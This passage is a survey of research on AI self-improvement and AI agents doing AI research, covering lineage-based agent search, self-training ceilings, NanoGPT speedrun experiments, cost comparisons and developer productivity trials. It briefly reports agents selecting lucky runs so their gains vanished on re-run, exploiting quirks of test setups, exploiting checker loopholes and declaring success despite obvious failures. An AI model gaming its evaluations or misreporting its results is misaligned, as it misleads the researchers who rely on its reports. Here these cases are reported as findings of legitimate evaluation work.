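The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores because editing an agent is itself a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at editing agents. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by comparing the measures that guide the search in different systems with the eventual performance of an agent's line of descendants. For earlier systems, which rely on the agent's own benchmark score, the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.44. Squaring these figures shows that the score accounts for only 7 to 19% of the variation in descendants' performance.

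Their alternative is to judge an agent by its whole lineage. They add up the tests passed by the agent and all its descendants so far, then divide by the number of tests these agents have taken. In this invented example, each agent has three descendants:

| | Agent's own tests | Descendants' tests | Whole lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 of 60 | 60 of 180 | 90 of 240 (37.5%) |
| Agent B | 24 of 60 | 99 of 180 | 123 of 240 (51.3%) |

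The Huxley-Gödel Machine favours agents whose descendants perform well, even over agents with higher scores of their own. This lineage measure had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with long-run performance on the two benchmarks. The system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a new agent that keeps failing.

The best agent from the search solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% and 50% for two earlier systems. Its lead over the better of the two is two tasks. The reduction in computing is clearer, since the search used 2.38 times fewer processor hours. However, the lineage measure favors lineages whose members reach high scores, which may not be the ones that improve quickly, so it does not show whether later agents improve faster than earlier ones.

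Many successors followed. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) surveys 31 works on self-evolving agents and their scaffolds from 2025 and 2026. Scores have also risen. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), a system by Liu and colleagues reached 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot. But that system uses a newer language model, Qwen3.6, than the Darwin Gödel Machine did, so its lead does not measure progress in self-improvement.

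Several of the newer designs change how the search works:

- The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes, evolves a reviewer alongside the programmer. The reviewer gives feedback on each task before the full test.
- AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if it passes a hidden evaluation, which makes it harder for agents to adapt to the test.
- Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it is working on a task, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains.
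- Dream-RSI improves only the policy that decides what to explore, using simulations based on its past discoveries. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the underlying coding agent stays unchanged.

### Measuring the improver

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a system gets better at making improvements. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent cannot change the human-written procedure that turns its test logs into instructions for the next edit. A hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself.

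This freedom brought no clear advantage in programming. Hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, a gain of 18.3 points, compared with 16.5 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. They did have an advantage on other tasks, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. After 100 iterations, hyperagents scored 0.71 on new papers, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0. With its instructions rewritten by hand for this task, the older system scored 0.59, which is not significantly lower than the hyperagents' score.

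Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then measured the ability to improve separately. A fixed meta agent M gets k attempts to improve a task agent A, and

imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of A

Holding M fixed is important, because otherwise M could improve during the test. The meta agents had evolved on paper review and on designing rewards for a simulated robot. The new task was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, on which both the original and the evolved task agents started at 0. The median gains over five runs were:

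| Meta agent | Task agent | Gain after 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.00 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.10 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.62 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the evolved meta agent, which had acquired, for example, a record of scores across generations and a memory of why earlier changes had failed. Agents that had evolved in the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine showed a gain of 0. A system's ability to make improvements can therefore itself improve, in a way that carries over to unfamiliar work.

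The size of the effect is less certain. The original task agent scored 0 because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the 0.62 gain comes from fixing the format rather than from better grading. The original meta agent failed to make even that fix in most runs.

The advantage also shrank over longer runs. When the meta agents could keep editing themselves for 200 iterations, runs that started from evolved hyperagents reached 0.64 and runs that started from the original one reached 0.61, a difference that is not statistically significant. The evolved hyperagents had also already gone through 100 iterations on the earlier tasks. In the terms of the first section, the result resembles a one-time head start more than a lasting rise in the rate of improvement. However, both groups may have been approaching the limit of what the frozen language model could do, which would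 hide a difference in speed.

Sunehag's definition of recursive self-improvement requires gains to continue along a chain of successors, but this experiment tests only one transfer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement. Their results also do not show whether such a loop would meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which depends on how quickly further gains get harder to find.

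### Models trained on their own output

Scaffold experiments leave the language model unchanged. In a second kind of loop, the model writes several answers to each question, judges them, and is retrained on the ones it judged to be good. No new information enters the loop, so any gain depends on the model being better at judging answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define this difference precisely in *Mind the Gap* and call it the generation-verification gap.

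Let f(y | x) be the probability that model f gives answer y to question x, and let J(f) be the average quality of its answers, such as the share that are correct. A verifier g scores each answer. A rule w turns the score into a weight, in the simplest case 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Filtering then gives a new distribution of answers,

f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w(score of y)

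and the gap is the improvement due to filtering:

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f)

In self-improvement, the same model generates answers (f) and judges them (g). Suppose it answers a question 100 times and gets 40 right. As a judge, it accepts 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted answers, 60% are right, compared with 40% of all the answers, so the gap is 20 points. If the model learns to imitate the accepted answers perfectly, its accuracy rises from 40% to 60%.

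The result of the next round depends on whether the judge's mistakes are random. If they are, the judge again accepts three quarters of the right answers and a third of the wrong ones, and accuracy rises to 77%, then to 88% in the round after that. But if the judge always accepts the same wrong answers, the retrained model produces only answers that the judge accepts. The second round of filtering then removes nothing, so the gap is zero and accuracy stays at 60%.

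Song and colleagues ran the loop on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and larger models levelled off about as soon as smaller ones. With a cruder judging method, in which the model only labels an answer correct or incorrect, the 7-billion-parameter model's gap nearly vanished after one round.

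The models' answers also became less varied. After several rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model was more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the model failed to identify rare correct answers and converged on common wrong ones. Training on its own output had therefore removed some of the varied answers that later rounds would need.

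Accuracy alone can make the loop look better than it is. For the two smaller models, the first round raised accuracy by more than the gap, because training also taught them to put answers in the expected format. The hyperagent experiment had the same problem, since its starting score of 0 was partly due to unreadable output.

Whether there is a gap to exploit also depends on the task. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model tested, even though the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% and had a gap of 17 percentage points. The smaller models had almost no gap because they could not reliably check solutions, even though checking a sudoku is easy in principle.

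Bigger models did have an advantage within a round. With a suitable judging method, the relative gap (the gain divided by the room left for improvement) rose steadily with the computing used to train the model. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three judging methods gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points separately, and combining them by keeping only answers that passed all three gave 3.7. Better judging can therefore raise the limit on improvement, though larger models do not need more rounds to reach it.

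### A curve with a ceiling

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned this idea into a model of the whole training curve. They measure uncertainty, which is low when the model assigns high probability to an answer. Let U_s be the uncertainty of ordinary answers and U_v that of the best answers after the model has judged several. The difference G = U_s − U_v drives improvement:

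dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Time t is in epochs, or passes through the training questions, and α, β, k and b are constants. Ordinary answers improve faster than selected ones, so α is larger than β. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b)

The gap shrinks more slowly as it approaches b/k, and the uncertainty of ordinary answers follows an exponential curve towards a limit:

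U_s(t) = U_∞ + C × e^(−k(α − β)t)

The constant C is the total improvement available at the start, and it increases with the initial gap. In one experiment with a one-billion-parameter model, the decay rate k(α − β) was 0.244 per epoch. At that rate, half of the remaining improvement occurs every 2.8 epochs, and 91% of the total occurs within ten epochs.

Sun and colleagues trained several small models for ten epochs. The table shows accuracy on the training questions, so it probably overstates the gain on new questions. The last column covers runs that also used some answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. MATH is a set of competition problems.

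| Model and problems | Before | After self-training | With outside answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 30.3% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 36.0% | 49.2% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% |

The exponential curve fitted the uncertainty closely, with an R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. Sun and colleagues estimated the ceiling from completed runs, using the same ten epochs that the curve had to fit, so the result does not show that the curve can forecast the ceiling. They suggest estimating it from the first few epochs instead, but do not report how accurate such a forecast would be. Many smooth curves that level off would fit an exponential well, so the close fit is only modest evidence for the proposed mechanism.

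Lower uncertainty also does not guarantee better answers. In most of the experiments, accuracy rose as uncertainty fell. But when two of the Phi models judged their answers to MATH problems as simply true or false, accuracy eventually fell along with uncertainty. These models were becoming more confident in wrong answers, which the fitted curve would not have shown.

Sun and colleagues compared versions of one model at three stages of development and found that further training did not make it faster at improving itself. The rate coefficient α was 146.3 for the least trained version and 16.0 for the fully trained version, whose training included reinforcement learning. A model that has already closed much of its gap has less left to learn from itself.

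### External checkers

These ceilings apply to models that judge their own work. A proof checker or a test suite supplies information that the model lacks, and its criteria don't loosen as the model learns what it accepts. With a perfect checker, every accepted answer is correct, so the gap remains as long as the model gets a question right on some attempts and wrong on others. Most of the models in Song and colleagues' test could not judge their own Sudoku solutions, but a few lines of ordinary code can do so without error.

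The best-known success is older than today's language models. In 2017, programs that trained by playing against themselves became superhuman at Go and chess, where the rules determine who has won. The loop ran for far more than two or three rounds, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that people designed the learning algorithm and that it never changed.

Developers of language models now put a lot of effort into outside checks. Scale AI, which supplies training data, said in February 2026 that nearly half of its new model-training projects involved reinforcement-learning environments, which combine tasks with a way of scoring attempts. Sunehag sees this as one sign of how human expertise is entering the training of new models. Training of this kind depends on a growing supply of tasks and tests from outside, so it is not evidence that a model can keep improving alone.

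Checked results can also make later work easier without any retraining. In September 2026, roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents working for 88 hours proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a smooth outside force, can break down in finite time. The proof came with a version for the proof checker Lean. Sunehag reports that a paper posted the next day used a language model to inspect the Lean version and prove a further result. This is a single case of reuse, and it does not show whether the agents became faster at proving theorems.

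Self-improvement has limits even with an external checker. The checker can have loopholes, as Sakana's timing tests did, and many kinds of work have no reliable checker. The loop also stalls on questions the model never answers correctly, because it then has no correct answers to learn from. Practice on easier problems may eventually enable the model to answer them, but someone has to supply problems of the right difficulty. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe their own system's fixed set of tasks as a limitation and propose that future versions generate new tasks as their abilities grow.

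## Experiments with AI agents that do AI research

The agents in the previous section edited their own scaffolds or trained on their own answers. In other experiments, researchers give agents an ordinary AI research task, such as making a model train faster, and compare the results with what people achieved on the same task.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-documented problem of this kind is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on web text it did not train on. Contestants may change the network design, the optimiser, the settings and the low-level code. The contest began in May 2024 with a training run of about 45 minutes for a model the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters).

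In April 2026, METR reviewed the 77 records that 36 contributors had set in the NanoGPT speedrun. These records had cut the training time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time was already down to 3 minutes by January 2025. Training therefore became about 40% faster each month for the first eight months and about 5% faster each month for the next fourteen.

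The early contestants were mostly catching up with published research. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0-fold to adaptations of existing work, and 1.6-fold to ideas invented in the contest. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, the optimiser Muon, which cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. A third of the later records came from inventions, but each saved much less time.

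Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged all four to be real improvements of shallow or moderate depth, much like a random sample of recent human records. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. Nobody outside the teams knows how many failed attempts came before these successes or how closely people directed the agents, so the records do not show how productive the agents were.

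### Repeating a known speedup

Because the contest preserves the code for every record, researchers can give an agent one record and ask it to produce the next. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, built 19 such tasks. Their score is the fraction of the known speedup that the agent recovers:

FSR = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

Here t_old is the training time of the record the agent starts from, t_new is the training time of the next human record, and t_agent is the training time the agent achieves. This measure is the realised share from the first section, with the human record in place of a prediction. For example, the record before Muon took 31.4 minutes and the Muon record took 24.9. An agent that started from the older code and reached 28.8 minutes would have recovered 2.6 minutes of the 6.5-minute improvement, or 40%.

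Without hints, no combination of model and scaffold recovered more than 20% on average. The agents did better when they received a description of the change they were supposed to make. These are the averages for two of the four models, with the scaffold that performed best overall:

| Hints | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 43% | 16% |
| Description in words | 17% | 7% |
| Short paper | 25% | 20% |
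| All three | 46% | 41% |

Even with all three hints, the better model recovered less than half of the speedup, so finding the idea was only part of the difficulty. Many attempts crashed. One record depended on FlexAttention, a software library that may have been too recent to be in the models' training data, but giving the models its documentation made their results slightly worse.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a version in which o3-mini had to build on its own code instead of starting each task from the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human code, it had recovered 60% of the second. A loop in which each improvement builds on the last can therefore break down much sooner than scores on separate tasks suggest.

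These models date from early 2025, and later ones are much better at this kind of work.

### Newer models on the optimiser track

The speedrun has a separate track in which contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings, such as the learning rate. They try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible, however long each step takes. Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models and builds tools for research agents, has run two large experiments on this track.

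In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, worked for about two weeks in May and carried out roughly 10,000 training runs. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

The agents had a lot of human help, however. They could read the contest's public proposals, and the winning recipe relied on methods that people had recently posted there. The staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. In one part of the experiment, where every idea had to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline.

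For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, in August 2026, the company cut off internet access and tested 18 models in 153 runs. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human proposal needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got to 2,726, so it closed

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564/690 = 81.7%

of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% and GPT-5.5 only 8.1%. Prime Intellect required somewhat stronger statistical evidence than the contest does, which had raised the baseline from 3,250 steps to 3,290. If the human proposal also needed 40 more steps under the stricter rule, Fable 5's share would be 87%.

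GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps in May with access to other people's methods, but stopped at 3,234 in August without that access. The August run was also much shorter, at about a day, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of internet access. Still, it suggests that much of the May result came from combining public ideas.

Fable 5 made half of its eventual gain in the first 24 hours, reaching 3,010 steps, and took more than a week to make the other half. The 81.7% is a best case, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one. Two runs of the same model were about 54 steps apart after a day.

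Most of the models found similar ideas but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models rejected an idea after one unlucky run, or after their own code had crashed. Stronger ones repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also began to test pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect could not tell whether this was a limit of the models or of the contest.

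### What the same money would buy from people

An agent that closes a gap may still not be worth its cost. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that accounts for cost, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and human researchers would make equal progress on a problem. The agent would make more progress than the researchers on a smaller budget, and less on a larger one.

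METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contestants said they had spent about 142 hours on six NanoGPT records that brought a combined 9.8% improvement, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for the other records and arrived at 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The same gain had cost only about $200 before the 19th record, when contestants could still copy known techniques.

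METR then let six models work on the 78th record, which took 85.56 seconds, with budgets of around $10,000 each. The budget covered both the model and its experiment compute. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300:

- Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 appeared to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR re-ran their code. They had selected lucky runs.
- GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300.
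- Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster and had the longest horizon, $3,300.

At METR's rate, people would have produced an improvement of about 4% for $10,000, so Opus 4.8 delivered less than 40% of what the money could have bought. The contest's maintainer estimated that only 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5 was fit to merge, which leaves improvements of about 0.9% and 0.5%. He rejected changes tuned so closely to the exact target that they would probably fail elsewhere, and described much of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs". But he liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads data, which the agent had found by examining how long each step took.

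The horizon depends heavily on the assumed price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 horizon | GPT-5.5 horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the price of human work changes the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120 and reverses the order of the two models. The speedups of 1 to 1.5% are much more certain. The price of human work is probably too low because it leaves out the research papers that inspired some records and the hours contestants spent just thinking or talking about ideas. The agents' costs are probably too high because METR gave them constant access to 32 chips, and experiments used 70 to 90% of most budgets. METR expects a more economical setup to save money but not to increase the final speedup much.

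The experiment also tests only agents working alone, and a person using an agent might do better than either alone. Other systems have gone a little further in the same contest. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that a system from the company Recursive cut the training time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5 (2.8%). At METR's rate, people would take about 44 hours to make the same reduction.

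### Why automated progress slows

An agent that finds a 1% improvement for less than a person would charge usually won't find 10% if it is run ten times. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person is slower but can reach every branch. Once the low apples are gone, a second robot of the same height can't reach any of the rest.

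Let λ be the share of apples within the agent's reach. Let x_H and x_A be the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which each finds apples per unit of money. Then

share remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can. As an invented example, suppose that the agent can reach 30% of the apples and works five times as fast per dollar, with r_H = 0.1 and r_A = 0.5 per thousand dollars. Working separately on identical trees, they would find these shares:

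| Budget | Agent alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 12% | 10% |
| $2,300 | 20% | 21% |
| $5,000 | 28% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon is just under $2,300. A research manager should stop paying for the agent long before that, however, at the point where another dollar spent on people would bring as much. Cunningham and Shetty give this point as

x_A = (1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)]

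which is about $1,080 in the example. By then the agent has found 12.5% of the apples. People would have needed $1,335 to find as many, so the agent has saved about $260. An agent with a horizon of over $2,000 can thus be worth only a few hundred dollars on a given problem.

In this model, an agent brings a one-time jump, after which people continue to make progress at their old proportional rate from a better starting point. In the growth models described earlier, by contrast, AI raises the rate of progress for as long as it is used. Each new generation of agents that reaches higher branches brings another jump, and frequent releases can make these jumps look like smooth, faster progress.

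Fable 5's slowing gains fit this picture, as do METR's L-shaped curves, which show quick progress at first and little later. The dependence on the starting point also fits, since an agent finds fewer improvements in code that another agent has already worked on. The 78th NanoGPT record already contained some AI contributions, which may have lowered METR's estimates.

The model is deliberately simple and assumes that nobody discovers new apples and that an agent's reach never changes during the work. In practice, a human invention such as Muon creates many new settings for agents to tune, and agents also help people work faster. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 in Prime Intellect's test also suggests that an agent's reach can grow a lot from one model to another. Cunningham and Shetty show that these jumps could become self-sustaining if each generation improved the next by more than it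 had been improved. Whether that happens depends on how many fairly simple improvements are still undiscovered, which nobody has measured.

### Gains in real use

Google has used discoveries made by its agent AlphaEvolve in its own systems. AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to write and refine programs, and keeps the versions that score best on an automatic test. Cunningham and Shetty write that it made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster and found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. Google said the faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

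Amdahl's law, run backwards, shows how much of the training time the kernel must have taken. A step that becomes 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23 = 81.3% of its former time, a saving of 18.7%. If f is the kernel's share of the original training time,

f × 0.187 = 0.01, so f = 0.053

The kernel therefore took about 5% of the training time (4.3% if "23% faster" means that it took 23% less time). Even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only about 5%, which limited what AlphaEvolve could gain by working on this kernel alone. Gemini did help to shorten Gemini's training, but a 1% saving is far too small to noticeably speed up the next round.

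Many small gains can add up, however. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI and later head of AI at Tesla, tested this on a small scale with a project called autoresearch. An agent repeatedly edited the training code of a small language model, trained the model for about five minutes on one chip, and kept the edit if the loss fell. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the project drew wide attention online.

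In about two days the agent tried some 700 changes, about 20 of which (3%) helped. Karpathy then applied them to a model with 24 layers, twice as many as in the search. They still helped, and their benefits added up. The training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The test on a larger model matters because a search through 700 noisy results will always find some apparent improvements, and one of the agent's changes was only a different random seed.

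The changes were modest, such as adjusted constants in AdamW, and Karpathy did not regard them as groundbreaking research, but he had missed them when working on the code by hand. How much human work they replaced depends on how well optimised the code already was. An 11% gain would take a person 176 hours at the rate of late NanoGPT records (16 hours per 1%), but about 15 hours at the rate of early ones.

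Anthropic's study of automated researchers had a much larger gain on its benchmark and a much smaller one in use. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. The usual score resembles the fraction of speedup recovered:

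gap recovered = (P − P_weak) / (P_strong − P_weak)

P is the strong model's performance after training on the weak model's labels, P_weak is the weak model's own performance, and P_strong is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. Human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between P_weak and P_strong, and the agents recovered 97%.

Anthropic then tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. The agents tended to exploit quirks of the models and data they were given, which may not exist elsewhere. The result shows that a method with a near-perfect benchmark score can have no measurable benefit on a production model, but a single trial of one method does not show that such discoveries never transfer.

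Both searches optimised an automatic score on small models. Karpathy's search found general-purpose settings for a larger version of the same network. Anthropic's search found a method for one experimental setup, which then had to be applied in a very different one. The search's similarity to the intended use probably matters more than the score it reaches.

### From an idea to a finished result

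Unlike optimisation contests, which come with a question and a way to score answers, most research requires someone to choose the question and decide what would count as an answer. In such research, a promising idea can look much better before anyone carries it out than afterwards.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had experts rate research proposals on language models without knowing who had written them. The experts rated the AI-generated ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. For a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers recruited 43 experts to carry out randomly assigned ideas from both groups. Each spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing whether the idea came from an AI or a human.

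The scores of the AI-generated ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. This is unusually good evidence because random assignment made the people who carried out the work equally skilled, on average, in both groups. However, the AI-generated ideas came from a 2024 model, so the size of the gap may have changed.

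The finding matters for predicted speedups because testing an idea takes much more time and compute than generating it. If an AI system produces ten times as many proposals but a smaller share of them work, researchers spend more of their time and experiment compute on failures. A forecast based on how good the proposals look would then overstate the end-to-end speedup.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with six AI agents, each responsible for one stage of the work. Three attempts failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating their idea. The fourth led to a paper that was accepted at Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required an AI system as first author.

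When an implementation became difficult, the agents drifted towards a simpler method than they had planned. They also lost track of earlier decisions and declared success despite obvious failures. Four attempts are too few for a meaningful success rate. However, these weaknesses explain why the speedrun suits agents so well. Its target loss is fixed, so agents cannot switch to an easier question, and Prime Intellect's agents could not declare a record until a program they could not edit had checked eight training runs.

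Prime Intellect's agent mostly recombined existing ideas. That is also less of a disadvantage in the speedrun than in open-ended research, because a combination of known methods can set a record. A poor first attempt is easier to correct in the speedrun too, since another experiment takes minutes and shows whether the change helped. An agent writing a report gets no comparable feedback when it emphasises the wrong finding.

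## Randomised trials and surveys of people working with AI

The agents in the previous section mostly worked alone. In everyday software development and research, people choose the tasks, direct the AI and check its output, so the speedup also depends on them. To measure it, researchers compare work people do with AI to similar work they do without it. Asking people how much AI helps is far cheaper, but they can be wrong even about whether it speeds them up or slows them down.

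### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer requested.

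When developers could use AI, tasks took 19% more time. Nearly everyone had expected the opposite:

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers, after the study | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

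When a predicted gain turns into a loss, the gap in percentage points is a clearer measure of the error than the realised share. The gap is 43 points for the developers' own forecast and 58 for the economists'. The realised share is (100 − 119) / (100 − 76), or −79%, for the developers and −49% for the economists, which makes the economists look more accurate although their forecast was further from the truth.

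After the study, the developers still believed AI had saved them a fifth of their time. They could generally estimate task times fairly well, as their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. But a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster.

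Screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information when they used AI. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for output (4% of their time) and reviewed or cleaned it up (9%). They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI and so used it where it did not help. They knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors have. The researchers found evidence against six other causes, including cheating and an unfamiliar code editor, and the evidence on the remaining ten was unclear.

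### What random assignment can identify

The coin flip makes the two groups of tasks alike except for chance differences, so developers saving AI for harder tasks, for instance, cannot explain the result. Chance still matters with only 246 tasks. Tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but the developers had also forecast slightly longer times for them before the coin flip. Adjusting for those forecasts gives the 19% slowdown, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The true slowdown could therefore be close to zero, but a time saving of 24% is very hard to reconcile with the data.

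Developers also had to define each task before they knew whether they could use AI. This prevents a common error in which people appear more productive because they split the same work into more pieces.

The trial measured the effect of allowing developers to use AI, whether or not they used it. In the labelled recordings, developers did not use AI in 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed. If permission had no effect on those tasks, the slowdown on the others would be about 23% (0.19/0.836).

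The trial cannot show why developers were slower, because the researchers did not assign the possible causes at random. For example, the slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew better, but those tasks may also have differed in other ways. The trial also cannot show how AI changes which tasks people choose, because the developers listed their tasks in advance. Becker and colleagues say their result does not rule out a large speedup on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and they expected better models to help even in the setting they studied.

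### The follow-up that could not find a control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) explained that the results were unreliable. An increasing share of developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

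Withholding even a few tasks from a trial can hide most of a speedup. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each by hand. AI shortens seven of them to 1.9 hours and three to half an hour, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14.8, a saving of 26%. If the developer withholds the three tasks that AI shortens most, the measured saving is only 5%.

METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, work without AI would look quicker than it is. Timing had also become unreliable, because developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a single task had taken.

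METR (2026) nevertheless published the estimates:

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero. The change among the returning developers is large, but six of the original 16 did not come back, and those who did may differ from them. METR thinks the new figures probably understate the speedup, because the missing developers and tasks are the ones expected to gain most from AI. It believes AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

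An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. If the withheld tasks resembled this second group, including them would bring the average to between 6 and 12%. A much larger speedup would require the withheld tasks to be quite unlike any that developers submitted, which is possible given the task that would have taken 20 hours instead of two.

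One alternative METR proposed in February was to give everyone the same fixed task. Its November 2026 pilot, described in the first section, did this and also let every participant use AI, so that nobody had a reason to refuse. This meant the pilot could measure only the effect of switching from one model to another.

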